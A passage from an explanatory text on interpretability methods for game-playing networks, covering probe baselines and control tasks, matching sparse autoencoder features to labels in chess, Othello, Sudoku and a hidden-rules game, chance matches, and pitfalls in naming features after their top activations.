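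Another baseline is an untrained network of the same design. AlphaZero's input has only 7,616 numbers, less than half as many as a layer, so even random weights mix the input into many new combinations, some of which may happen to track the concept. To pass this test, a concept must score higher in the trained network than in the untrained one. Many AlphaZero concepts do, since their scores are low before training.

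Probes don't always separate a trained network from an untrained one. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) examined a policy trained to build molecules. Linear probes predicted drug-likeness with a score of 0.586 on the trained network and 0.581 on an untrained one, and for every other property the trained network was ahead by at most 0.036. Only the trained network could build high-reward molecules, so training had clearly taught the policy something that the probes weren't sensitive to.

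A single untrained network may be unusually good or bad by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends a formal test against several random networks. Twenty are enough for a 5% threshold, because if training made no difference, the trained network would beat all 20 only one time in 21. The test takes little compute because the extra networks don't need training. A study with many concepts needs a stricter threshold, since with 209 concepts, about ten would pass at a given layer by luck.

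The last baseline is a control task, which keeps the activations but replaces the labels with ones that have no real meaning. It measures how well the probe can do by learning arbitrary associations. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced the idea for language models. Their real task was to predict each word's part of speech. In the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and kept it the same in every sentence, so a probe could succeed only by recognising the word and memorising its label. They define

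$$\text{selectivity}=\text{accuracy on the concept}-\text{accuracy on the control}.$$

The random labels must follow some pattern that carries over to the test set. McGrath and colleagues also tried random labels, but drew a separate random number for each position. Their probes scored zero everywhere, as any probe would, because one position's random number doesn't help predict another's. This test can reveal mistakes in the procedure, but it doesn't measure what the probe can memorise.

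A game has no vocabulary, so the researcher has to find another shortcut that a probe could exploit. In chess, an obvious shortcut is the stage of the game, especially because AlphaZero's input includes a move counter. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes a control that would suit this case, although it was designed for steps in a language model's reasoning. The control shuffles the real labels among all the states at the same step, so each step keeps its proportion of positive labels but the labels no longer match the individual states. For Hex, Lovering and colleagues instead used boards with consistently shuffled cells.

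In an invented example, a probe for "the player has a passed pawn" (one that no enemy pawn can block or capture on its way to promotion) is right on 900 of 1,000 test positions (90%). Half the positions come from early in the game, where the label is true 15% of the time, and half from late in the game, where it is true 85% of the time. The researcher then shuffles the labels separately within the early and late positions and trains a control probe on them. The control can learn nothing about pawns, but it can learn to output "no" early and "yes" late, which is right 85% of the time. Selectivity, the original probe's accuracy minus the control's, is therefore only 5 percentage points, a third of the gap between 85% and a perfect score. Another concept with 75% accuracy and a control at 50% would have a selectivity of 25 points, which is much better evidence that the concept can be read from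 the network, despite the lower accuracy.

Real probes can even score below their controls. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), a probe trained to read an object's colour from a language model scored 82%, while the control scored 88%. Without the control, the study would have wrongly reported that all six of its models encoded colour in a form the probe could read.

Selectivity doesn't replace the other baselines. A probe for "White has a queen" would be highly selective on the raw board, without any network. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) takes high selectivity to show that the network's representation "genuinely encodes the target property", which is too strong a conclusion for game agents.

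### How strong a probe to use

A linear probe can only add up activations. A small neural network can combine them in more complicated ways, so it may find concepts that a linear probe misses. But it may also compute the concept itself instead of reading it from the activations. Hewitt and Liang measured this trade-off on the part-of-speech task. The table gives accuracy in per cent and selectivity in percentage points.

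| Probe | Concept | Control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The larger neural network gained a tenth of a point on the real task and over 21 points on the meaningless one. Shrinking its hidden layer fixed much of this problem with almost no loss of accuracy on the real task. Dropout, a popular way to restrain neural networks by randomly switching off units during training, did not reliably help. The language model's first layer had slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second was more selective (31.4 points against 26.0). Plots of score by layer should therefore include the control's score at each layer.

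Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue that it makes no sense to handicap the probe if the aim is to measure how much information the activations hold about a concept, because the best-performing probe gives the closest estimate. They also point out the awkward consequence that the activations cannot contain more information about the concept than the input did, since processing an input can lose information but never add any.

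Weak probes are useful for testing whether a game-playing network represents a concept. A chess position already determines whether the king is in check, so a strong enough probe could always work it out from the raw board. Researchers want to know whether the network has done some of that work, and a weak probe tests this because it can't do much of the work itself.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) probed a Sokoban agent for the direction, if any, in which it would next push a box off each square. This is an action label because it depends on the agent's later moves. The smallest probe used only the 32 activations at that square and had 160 parameters, far too few to solve the puzzle, yet it vastly outperformed probes on the raw observation. Adding the eight neighbouring squares to the input hardly improved this probe,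 but it considerably improved the raw-observation baseline. The network must already have brought information from elsewhere on the board to that square, although this result alone doesn't show how.

Weak probes can also miss information that the network represents. McGrath and colleagues describe a hypothetical group of 64 neurons, one per square, in which the neuron for the enemy queen's square is active whenever the player can capture her. Together these neurons encode whether the queen can be captured on any square, but a sparse probe may keep weights only for the squares where queens are most often captured, and so miss captures on the others.

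A probe can also fail because of how the label is worded. Linear probes for "black" and "white" discs did poorly on Othello-GPT, but *How GPT learns layer by layer* (2025) recounts that a linear probe succeeded once the labels became "mine" and "theirs", even though both pairs describe the same board. If the network stores "mine", "black" means "mine" on Black's turns and "theirs" on White's, and no weighted sum can compute a rule that reverses every turn. Garg found that with the new labels, the linear probe reached 99% and covered 92% of the gap above the floor. It therefore makes sense to write game labels from the point of view of the player to move, as McGrath and colleagues did.

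Sometimes a concept can be read only with a stronger probe. In *Reasoning Theater* (2026), a linear probe correctly predicted a language model's final answer to multiple-choice questions 32% of the time. A probe that could learn which parts of the model's reasoning to use was correct 88% of the time, but scored 28% when trained on random labels. If those labels were random for each question, this control has the same weakness as AlphaZero's and doesn't rule out that the stronger probe partly computed the answer itself.

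A researcher can start with a linear probe and add a small neural network as a check, with a separate control for each. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) made a similar comparison with language models in repeated games. Its linear probes got worse at identifying the opponent's type as the task required more steps of inference, and a neural network with two hidden layers declined in the same way, so the linear restriction could not fully explain the drop. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) avoids tuning the probe's size by counting the bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. A probe that needs a complicated rule or a lot of data therefore gets a worse score, even if it ends up accurate.

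If the linear probe fails and the small neural network succeeds well above its control, it is fair to conclude that the information is present but not in linear form. If both fail, the concept may still be present. *Excess Separability* (2026) notes that a negative result is only weak evidence of absence and applies only to the part of the network the researcher tested.

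## Matching discovered features to labels and scoring the match

Unlike probes, sparse autoencoder features come without labels. There are thousands of them, identified only by number, and the researcher has to find out which, if any, match labels such as "buzzsaw ahead" or "the king is in check". The data are just a record of which labels are true and which features are on in each of many game states. The search is hard because comparing 8,000 features with 50 labels means checking 400,000 pairs, and some of them will look like good matches whatever the agent has learned.

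### Scoring one feature against one label

A feature's activation is a number, so the researcher first picks a threshold above which the feature counts as firing. The simplest choice is zero. Let TP be the number of states where the feature fires and the label is true, FP the number where it fires and the label is false, and FN the number where the label is true but the feature stays off. Precision P, recall R and the F1 score are then

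$$P=\frac{TP}{TP+FP},\qquad R=\frac{TP}{TP+FN},\qquad F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

In the CoinRun example, the best buzzsaw feature fired on 60 of the 100 buzzsaw frames and on 60 other frames. Its precision is 0.5, its recall 0.6 and its F1 0.55. When precision and recall are far apart, F1 stays close to the lower one. The Leela feature for the square where the preferred move starts has a precision of 0.88 and a recall of 0.017, so its F1 is only 0.03. A plain average would be 0.45, which is much too high for a feature that misses about 98% of cases.

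The chance level of F1 depends on how often the label is true. A feature that is always on has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the label's base rate q, so its F1 is 2q/(1+q). That is 0.02 if the label is true in 1% of states, 0.4 if it is true in a quarter of them, and 0.67 if it is true in half. An F1 of 0.5 is therefore a strong result for a label true in 1% of states, but lower than an always-on feature would score for a label true in half of them.

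### Ways to pair features with labels

The simplest method matches each label to the feature with the highest F1 score for that label. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) calls this one-to-one matching, although the rule lets one feature match two labels. On CoinRun levels where the coin is always at the end, the same feature could be the best match for both "near the coin" and "near the end of the level", and the results would list two concepts where the agent has one feature. A strict one-to-one assignment uses each feature at most once and chooses the set of pairs with the highest total score. One of the two labels must then be matched to its second-best feature, and a sharp drop in its score suggests that both labels had been matched to the same feature.

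Picking a single feature works badly when the autoencoder has split a concept across several features. One feature might fire for buzzsaws on the ground and another for buzzsaws on platforms. Each would be precise but would miss the other's cases. The researcher can then combine them with "or", so the group fires whenever any member does.

A decision tree starts from one feature and predicts when it is on, using a series of yes/no questions about the labels, such as "is a buzzsaw within two squares?" and then "is the character on the ground?". The tree can describe a feature that matches a combination of labels nobody thought to list. But a tree with ten levels of questions can have 1,024 endpoints, which is too many for anyone to summarize in a name.

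Two summary scores for a whole set of features come from Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*. Coverage is the average, over all labels g in a list G, of the best F1 that any single feature achieves:

$$\text{coverage}=\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g\in G}\max_{t}\,\max_{i}\,F_1(\phi_{i,t};g).$$

φ_{i,t} is 1 when the activation of feature i exceeds a fraction t of its maximum, and 0 otherwise. The threshold t takes ten values from 0 to 0.9.

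Board reconstruction predicts each label with a group of features joined by "or". On one set of games, the researcher finds every feature that predicts the label with a precision of at least 0.95. On other games, the label counts as predicted whenever any of these features fires. The predictions for all the squares form a guess at the whole board, and the score is the F1 of that guess, averaged over positions. False positives lower this score, which matters a great deal when the groups are large.

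### The Game of Hidden Rules study

Tan and colleagues used groups joined by "or" to study an agent trained with reinforcement learning. Each episode of their game starts with nine objects on a board. The agent picks an object and one of four buckets. If the game accepts the move, the object disappears; otherwise it stays. At the start of each episode, the game secretly chooses one of two rules.

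| Object shape | Bucket under Rule 1 | Bucket under Rule 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Circle | 0 | 1 |
| Star | 1 | 3 |
| Square | 2 | 0 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 |

Colour and position are visible but irrelevant. The two rules disagree about every shape, so a single move that fits one of them shows which is in force. But even a perfect player has to guess on the first move and is wrong half the time. This averages half a rejected move per nine objects, or about 0.056 per object.

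The agent is a six-layer Transformer with 256 activations per token. Its input contains the current board and up to eight earlier rounds, including the moves and whether the game accepted them. It outputs the chosen object's horizontal coordinate, then its vertical coordinate, then the bucket. The agent first learned by imitating successful moves generated by a script. By the end of this stage, it pointed to a real object 99.97% of the time but chose the script's bucket only 57.6% of the time. Tan and colleagues then trained it for 10,000 episodes with Advantage Actor-Critic, a standard reinforcement learning method that makes an action more likely if it turned out better than expected.

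They froze the agent's weights before analysing it, so anything it works out within an episode has to come from the history in its input. In the episodes they show, the agent first plays by Rule 2 and switches to Rule 1 after a move is rejected. They call this evidence qualitative and give no overall rate of rejected moves to compare with 0.056.

The autoencoder's input h is the agent's hidden state at each of the three outputs. The encoder E and the decoder D work as in any sparse autoencoder, and a linear map G predicts the agent's action scores ℓ, the numbers from which the policy computes its probabilities, from the features z. Training minimises

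$$L=\lVert D(z)-h\rVert^2+\beta\lVert z\rVert_1+\alpha\lVert G(z)-\ell\rVert^2,\qquad z=E(h),$$

with α, the weight of the action term, set to 0.1.

The study scores the features against eight action labels, four for the shape of the chosen object and four for the chosen bucket. Because these are action labels, the circularity described earlier applies, and the action term strengthens it. The bucket is the last of the three outputs, and the study doesn't report separate scores for the three hidden states. Those scores would show whether the bucket features are already active when the agent is still choosing an object.

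The group for a label c contains every feature j whose precision reaches a threshold τ, and recall is the share of positive cases in which at least one member fires:

$$\text{Prec}(j,c)=P(c=1\mid z_j>0),\qquad D_c(\tau)=\{j:\text{Prec}(j,c)\ge\tau\},$$

$$\text{Recall}(c,\tau)=P\Bigl(\max_{j\in D_c(\tau)}z_j>0\;\Big|\;c=1\Bigr).$$

Raising τ can only shrink the group, so recall can only fall or stay the same. The study summarises the whole curve by its average height between τ = 0.30 and τ = 0.98, the normalised area under the curve:

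$$\text{nAUC}(c)=\frac{1}{0.98-0.30}\int_{0.30}^{0.98}\text{Recall}(c,\tau)\,d\tau.$$

The results come from 10,000 held-out samples. Recall and group precision are for τ = 0.8.

| Labels | Number | nAUC | Recall | Group precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 4 | 0.824 | 0.785 | 0.722 |
| Bucket | 4 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.513 |
| All | 8 | 0.912 | 0.892 | 0.617 |

The bucket labels match perfectly by recall and nAUC, but their group precision is much lower. When a bucket's group is active, the agent is choosing that bucket only about half the time. If the agent uses the four buckets equally often, a group with these scores must fire on 49% of all decisions. A rough F1 computed from the recall and group precision in the table is 0.68 for buckets and 0.75 for shapes, so the shape labels are the better match.

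### Why a group can be less precise than all its members

Every feature in these groups has a precision of at least 0.8, yet the bucket groups average 0.513. To see how this can happen, suppose the agent makes 1,000 decisions and chooses bucket 2 in 250 of them. The group for bucket 2 has 24 features. Each fires 50 times and is correct 40 times, so each has a precision of 0.8.

The features make 24 × 40 = 960 correct firings, which overlap heavily and together cover all 250 positive decisions. If the errors do not overlap at all, they add 24 × 10 = 240 different false alarms. The group then fires on 490 decisions and is right on 250 of them, so its recall is 1 and its precision is 250/490, or 0.51.

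If all 24 features had instead made the same 10 errors, the group's precision would have been 250/260, or 0.96. Each feature's precision is 0.8 in both cases, so a researcher can't infer the group's precision from it. Tan and colleagues give the same explanation for their low group precision and list the use of "or" among the study's limitations.

The obvious fix is to apply the standard to the group of features rather than to each one. The researcher can add features one at a time, starting with the most precise, and stop when the group's F1 on separate data no longer rises. Another option is to require at least two features to fire together. In the invented case, this removes all 240 false alarms. It also loses no positives if the correct firings are spread evenly, because three or four features then fire on each positive. Real features will share some errors, so the gain would be smaller.

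A stricter τ might also have helped. An nAUC of 1.000 means that recall for the bucket labels stays at or very near 1 even when every feature must reach a precision of 0.98. With one error per feature instead of ten, the invented group would have a precision of 250/274, or 0.91. The study reports the real group's precision only at τ = 0.8, but its precision at τ = 0.98 would be more useful.

Even a precise group of features for a bucket might not represent the bucket itself. Each bucket takes exactly two shapes across the two rules. Bucket 1, for example, takes stars under Rule 1 and circles under Rule 2. One of the features that Tan and colleagues illustrate fires most strongly early in an episode, when the agent puts a circle in bucket 1. If its weaker firings follow the same pattern, it belongs in both the "circle" and "bucket 1" groups. Together with a similar feature for stars, it could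 cover every use of bucket 1 even if the agent had no feature for bucket 1 itself. Scoring the eight combinations of shape and bucket as separate labels would help to distinguish features for a bucket from features for one shape in that bucket.

### Matches that arise by luck

A feature that fires only twice can easily have perfect precision. Suppose an autoencoder has 8,000 features, each of which fires twice at random, and a label is true a quarter of the time. The chance that the label is true both times a feature fires is 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16, so about 500 features will have perfect precision by luck and pass any threshold τ.

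Joining these 500 features with "or" makes the result look even better. If there are 10,000 decisions, 2,500 of them positive, the features fire 1,000 times in total, all scattered among the positives, and cover about a third of them. The group then has perfect precision and a recall of 0.33, even though the search covered only noise.

Features that rarely fire are common in practice. Rodrigues and Kang (2026) examined a Sudoku-solving network in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*. In the autoencoder, 704 of the 2,048 features never fired, and another 1,095 fired less than 0.1% of the time. Tan and colleagues don't state the size of their autoencoder, but one feature they illustrate is numbered 8720, so their search was probably at least as large as the one in the invented example.

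Requiring a minimum number of firings removes most of the matches that occur by chance. For a feature that fires n times at random, the number of correct firings follows a binomial distribution. The table uses a base rate of one quarter and a required precision of 0.8.

| Number of firings | Correct firings needed | Chance for a random feature | Expected among 8,000 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 6.3% | 500 |
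| 5 | 4 | 1.6% | 125 |
| 10 | 8 | 0.04% | 3 |
| 20 | 16 | 0.00004% | 0.003 |

The minimum number of firings has to rise with the label's base rate. If the label is true half the time, about 47 of 8,000 random features that fire 20 times each will still reach a precision of 0.8. This calculation assumes that firings are independent, but those in neighbouring frames are not, so the minimum should apply to the number of separate episodes in which a feature fires.

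Another safeguard is to select features on one set of episodes and score them on another. On fresh data, the combined precision of the 500 lucky features falls to about 0.25. The minimum is still necessary, because if each lucky feature fires only twice in the new data as well, about 31 of them will be perfect again.

Researchers can also measure how well features would match by chance by shuffling the labels among the decisions and repeating the whole search. In the invented case, the shuffled labels would produce the same recall of 0.33, so a recall of 0.4 on the real labels would mean little. Random labels revealed little about the AlphaZero probes, but they are useful when a search selects and scores features on the same data, because they reproduce the resulting inflation in scores. As with probes, it is best to shuffle only among decisions at the same step of an episode.

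Tan and colleagues report that their 10,000 samples were held out, presumably from the autoencoder's training. They don't report requiring a minimum number of firings, selecting features on separate data, or comparing the scores with those from shuffled labels. Chance is unlikely to explain a recall of 1.000, and the two features they illustrate are better supported because each profile summarises 64 decisions. But features that matched labels by chance could have raised the shape scores at strict thresholds, and without these checks readers can't tell by how much.

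A researcher who finds good matches should run the same search on an autoencoder whose directions have barely moved from their random starting values, to see how many of the matches depend on what the trained autoencoder learned. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes evidence that such barely trained autoencoders score close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

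### Coverage and reconstruction in chess and Othello

Two years before the Game of Hidden Rules study, Karvonen and colleagues used some of these safeguards. They selected high-precision features on 1,000 games and scored the reconstructed boards on 1,000 others. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026), which reuses the scores, reports that a feature also has to reach the precision of 0.95 on at least 10 positions. A feature that fires exactly ten times must therefore be right all ten times. At a base rate of one quarter, a random feature would do this about once in a million tries. Karvonen and colleagues describe no similar split of games for coverage, where picking the best of thousands of features could inflate the score a little.

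Their networks are small language models, not reinforcement learning agents. They learned to predict the next move in written game records, using 16 million human games for chess and 20 million games of random legal moves for Othello. Training involved no reward, and the Othello moves were not chosen to win. Work on Leela is closer to reinforcement learning, but *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (Poupart, 2024) interpreted Leela's features from the positions that activated them most, without scoring them against a list of labels.

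Karvonen and colleagues trained over 500 autoencoders for each game. The table compares the best scores for labels of the form "this piece is on this square" with those of linear probes and of autoencoders trained on a network with random weights.

| Method | Coverage, chess | Coverage, Othello | Reconstruction, chess | Reconstruction, Othello |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
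| Autoencoder, trained network | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Autoencoder, random network | 0.11 | 0.27 | 0.01 | 0.08 |

Reconstruction is much higher than coverage because many features fire for a particular arrangement of pieces, such as a white pawn on e4 and a white knight on f3. Such a feature is precise for both labels but misses most positions with a pawn on e4. It scores badly as a single match, but many such features joined by "or" can recover most of the board. The high F1 also shows that the groups' false alarms did not accumulate as they did in the Game of Hidden Rules.

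The gap in coverage between autoencoders and probes on Othello may be smaller than it looks. Cao and colleagues point out that the scoring code averages over 192 labels, 64 of which are for empty squares and always score zero, so coverage cannot exceed 0.667. If the published autoencoder score of 0.52 has the same ceiling, it is equivalent to 0.78 out of 1, and the gap to the probe's 0.99 shrinks by more than half.

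The results also depend on the choice of autoencoder. Cao and colleagues compared eight designs on the same layer of an Othello network, with roughly the same number of features active at a time, and the reconstruction score ranged from 0.46 to 0.94. When no features match a concept, the autoencoder may therefore have missed it even though the network represents it well.

For chess, Karvonen and colleagues also scored labels that matter for strategy. The random-network scores change how the results look.

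| Label (for the player to move) | Linear probe F1, trained network | Best feature F1, trained network | Best feature F1, random network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is in check | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.13 |
| Can capture en passant | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.06 |
| Has a queen | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Has both bishops | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Can give check | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Can capture the queen | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.09 |
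| Has a fork | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.07 |
| Has a pinned piece | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.25 |

The near-perfect 0.96 for "has a queen" is only slightly above the 0.93 for a random network, which has learned nothing. Players usually still have their queens early in the game, so a feature that tracks the move number can do well on this label. The 0.54 for "can give check" is also barely above the random network's 0.52. A feature that is always on would score 0.52 too if the label were true in 35% of positions. The 0.38 for a fork is lower than both scores but is much better evidence of a learned feature.

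The move number can also distort scores for the piece labels. Early in a game, most pieces are still on their starting squares, so knowing the move number is enough to guess much of the board. Karvonen and colleagues therefore did not count pieces on their starting squares. When they did count them, features from the chess network's first layer, which contains very little information about the board, had a reconstruction score of 0.52 instead of 0.01.

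### Features that match no single label

Coverage starts from the labels, so it doesn't measure features that match none of them. *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Zhang, 2026) starts from the features instead. The network learned to predict legal moves in random games on a 6-by-6 Othello board, so it is also not a reinforcement learning agent. Zhang trained a transcoder and a sparse autoencoder for each of the network's six layers, each with 8,192 possible features. For every feature that fired often enough, Zhang fitted a decision tree that predicted the feature from about 700 yes/no labels, such as "the opponent has a piece on square 8" and "nobody has played square 27 yet".

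| Layer | Transcoder features tested | Transcoder: F1 above 0.99 | Transcoder: F1 above 0.90 | Autoencoder: F1 above 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 258 | 58.1% | 84.9% | 35.8% |
| 1 | 444 | 16.7% | 75.7% | 28.2% |
| 2 | 647 | 10.4% | 67.5% | 20.7% |
| 3 | 896 | 4.9% | 48.7% | 15.4% |
| 4 | 542 | 4.1% | 57.6% | 10.2% |
| 5 | 2,938 | 1.8% | 70.8% | 6.8% |

Zhang concludes that early layers hold simple facts and later layers hold complex representations, but this pattern depends partly on the cut-off for counting a feature as well explained. At 0.99, the share of well-explained transcoder features falls steadily with depth. At 0.90, it falls until layer 3 and then rises again, reaching 71% in the last layer. Zhang notes that most of the last layer's moderate matches come from deep trees that people can't really understand, so the 71% figure overstates how many of those features people could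 name. A tree's depth should therefore always be reported with its score.

The F1 scores also come from samples with equal numbers of cases where the feature was on and off. In layer 0, an average of 13.6 of the transcoder's 543 working features are on at a time, so a typical feature is on in about 2.5% of positions. Suppose a tree is right 99% of the time both when such a feature is on and when it is off. In 10,000 real positions, it would correctly predict about 248 firings and wrongly predict 98, for a precision of 0.72. An F1 above 0.99 on balanced samples therefore doesn't mean that a tree is almost always right when it predicts a firing in real play, though some trees are perfect on their test samples and may hold up better.

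Zhang's minimum was three cases with the feature on and three with it off, which is very low. A label that is true half the time has a 1 in 32 chance of separating six such cases perfectly, in one direction or the other. Among 700 such labels, about 22 would do so by luck. Zhang scored the trees on validation data, which helps, but a validation set drawn from so few cases can't rule out many of these lucky matches.

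Zhang's thesis tests whether the trees or the labels were the problem when a feature had no good match, by fitting forests of 100 trees to the same labels. For 13% of transcoder features and 20% of autoencoder features, neither the single tree nor the forest reached an F1 of 0.9. More elaborate rules over the same labels didn't help, so the list of labels was probably missing whatever those features represent.

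Rodrigues and Kang got a more negative result for Sudoku. Their network, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, repeatedly revises its answer to a puzzle. It learned from solved puzzles, and only a small component that decides when to stop was trained by reinforcement learning. Linear probes on its activations detected whether a cell's digit was repeated in the same row, column or box, each with about 88% accuracy. Rodrigues and Kang then looked for autoencoder features specific to one of these constraints, or to another label such as "the puzzle gave this digit". They counted a feature as specific if its correlation with its best label was more than twice its correlation with any other. No feature met this criterion, and the one with the highest correlation had 0.41 with a repeated digit in the box and 0.40 with its next-best label.

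This test can fail a feature that matches one label exactly, because the labels are correlated. A wrong digit often breaks more than one constraint, and the probes for rows, columns and boxes had nearly the same direction. If two labels have a correlation of 0.6, a feature that matches one exactly will also have a correlation of 0.6 with the other, so it would fail. A fairer test would compare cells that differ in one constraint but agree on the others.

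Correlation also penalises a feature that covers only part of a concept. If a label is true in 250 of 1,000 cases and a feature fires on 40 of those 250 and nowhere else, the feature has perfect precision, but its correlation with the label is only 0.35. More than half of the features in the Sudoku autoencoder fired on fewer than 0.1% of cells. A feature that rare couldn't have a correlation above about 0.05 with a label that is true in 25% of cases, even with perfect precision.

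Rodrigues and Kang also removed features to see whether the solver needed them. Removing the 50 with the largest activations lowered the share of correct cells by 3.6 percentage points, and removing 50 random features lowered it by 3.4. They conclude that the computation is spread widely over the activations. But only 249 of the 2,048 features fired on more than 0.1% of cells, so a random 50 from the full list would contain about six of those 249. Much of both drops may come from replacing the real activations with the autoencoder's imperfect copy. Neither set of 50 was chosen for its match with a label, so the comparison doesn't show whether features for particular constraints exist.

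The study makes a good case that no single feature in this autoencoder represents one Sudoku constraint. It leaves open whether a group of rare, precise features does. To find out, researchers could set a minimum number of firings, select the most precise features on one set of puzzles, and measure the combined group's F1 on another set.

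## Naming a feature after looking at it, and how to test the name

When none of the labels on the list fits a feature, a researcher can write a new one by looking at when the feature fires. The researcher runs the network on many game states, collects the ten or twenty in which the feature is most active, and looks for something they have in common to use as the name. This is called post-hoc labelling. For example, if twenty frames from a CoinRun agent all show a buzzsaw just in front of the character, the researcher names the feature "buzzsaw ahead".

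Monroe and colleagues labelled features this way in Maia-3, one of their chess networks. Their transcoder has 8,192 features, and they annotated the positions that most strongly activate each of the first 20 in each layer. The order of the features is arbitrary, so these are close to a random sample, which is much better than showing only the clearest ones. The positions are not a random sample, though, because readers see only those with the strongest activations.

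Post-hoc labelling can find things that nobody thought to list beforehand. But the name is a guess based on a handful of extreme cases, and looking at those cases again won't reveal most of the ways it could be wrong.

### How names go wrong

Suppose the buzzsaw feature fires on 400 frames. When the frames are ranked by firing strength, a buzzsaw is ahead in 95 of the first 100, 70 of the second, 40 of the third and 15 of the last. The top twenty frames probably all show a buzzsaw, but the label is true in only 220 of the 400 firings, a precision of 0.55. Ahmed and colleagues describe the same pattern in their robots, where strong firings occur on a few similar frames and weak ones on many kinds of frame. They therefore include the firing level in the name. In the invented buzzsaw example, counting only the strongest 100 frames raises the precision to 0.95, but the name then leaves out 300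 firings that the rest of the network still receives.

*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) warns that pictures of the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly also encourage people to assume that the neuron is responsible for a clearly defined part of the task and that its behaviour is typical of the whole network. These inputs are not evidence for either assumption.

The inputs that activate a feature most strongly also depend on which dataset the researcher searches. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, read the ten sentences that most activated each of a set of neurons in BERT, a language model. In questions from the website Quora, the top sentences for neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia, they described historical events and began with a date. In novels, they described people taking things out of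 pockets and briefcases. A researcher could have confidently named the neuron from any one of these collections. Across four collections, the neurons averaged 2.5 different patterns each.

The same study measured how easily people see patterns. Two annotators read sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top cases or random ones. Both found a pattern in 80% of the top-case sets for neurons and 82% of those for random directions in the activations. In the sets of random sentences, both found a pattern 14% of the time, and at least one did 52% of the time. Finding a pattern in the top cases is therefore poor evidence that the network uses a direction to represent anything. BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction will resemble each other. Similarly, the top frames from a CoinRun agent could resemble each other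 merely because they come from the same two levels.

A name can also be too broad. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, examined features that earlier methods would classify as "reasoning features" because they are much more active on step-by-step reasoning than on other text. The researchers inserted a few of the words that most activated each feature into text that contained no reasoning. This activated 45% to 90% of the features, depending on the model, layer and dataset. For each remaining feature, a language model wrote counterexamples, both text without reasoning that activated the feature and paraphrases of real reasoning that did not. No feature passed all the tests.

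Ma and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect such names from sparse autoencoders. Suppose the activations on reasoning text are

$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g,$$

where v₁ is the direction of a cue that is always present, such as a favourite word, and g is a random vector of length about 1, spread over many other directions, that changes with the wording. If the autoencoder has a feature for every direction, its penalty λ on activity shrinks each coordinate by λ/2 and sets any coordinate smaller than that to zero. Take a = b = 1, λ = 0.5 and 100 other directions. The cue shrinks from 1 to 0.75. The other part is about as long in total, but it comes to only about 0.1 in each direction, so roughly 99% of its coordinates fall below 0.25 and vanish. In chess, danger to the king takes many forms, but an enemy queen beside the king always looks much the same. A feature named "king in danger"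 might track only the queen. The model is very simplified, so it shows that this can happen, not how often it does.

The opposite mistake is a name that is too narrow. If the top twenty positions all show a knight attacking a king and a rook, "knight fork" is the obvious name, even if the feature also fires more weakly for forks by other pieces.

Often several names fit equally well. The twenty buzzsaw frames are also consistent with "obstacle ahead" and "about to jump". Collecting more buzzsaw frames doesn't help, because the feature should fire in them under any of these names. Only frames that fit some of the names but not others can help tell them apart. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) describes the reverse problem, "descriptive collision", in which one description also fits unrelated features. For example, "tactical position" would probably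 fit hundreds of chess features without distinguishing between them.

The worst names are those that no observation could contradict.

### Untested claims about Atari agents

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, found such claims when they reviewed how researchers explain game-playing agents using saliency maps rather than features. A saliency map is a heatmap over the game screen that shows how strongly the network's output depends on each part of the picture, for example by blurring that part and measuring the change. They collected 46 claims about agents from 11 papers in a pool of 90. All 46 treated the bright areas as what the agent was focusing on, and 40 also explained its behaviour. Only 3 had further evidence. In one of these, researchers suspected that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised its route, so they put an extra pellet beside the route, and the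 agent didn't eat it.

Another claim was that an agent playing the submarine game Seaquest had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy and shot at it. Nobody had specified what the agent would have done differently if it had understood. A testable version would be that the agent shoots at divers as often as it shoots at enemies in the same place.

Atrey and colleagues recommend stating every claim in a fixed form:

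> {concepts X} are salient ⟹ the agent has learned {representation R}, resulting in {behaviour B}.

The researcher then changes the game state and checks whether the map changes as the claim predicts. They tried this on three claims of their own, using Toybox, a re-implementation of Atari games that lets the user edit the state.

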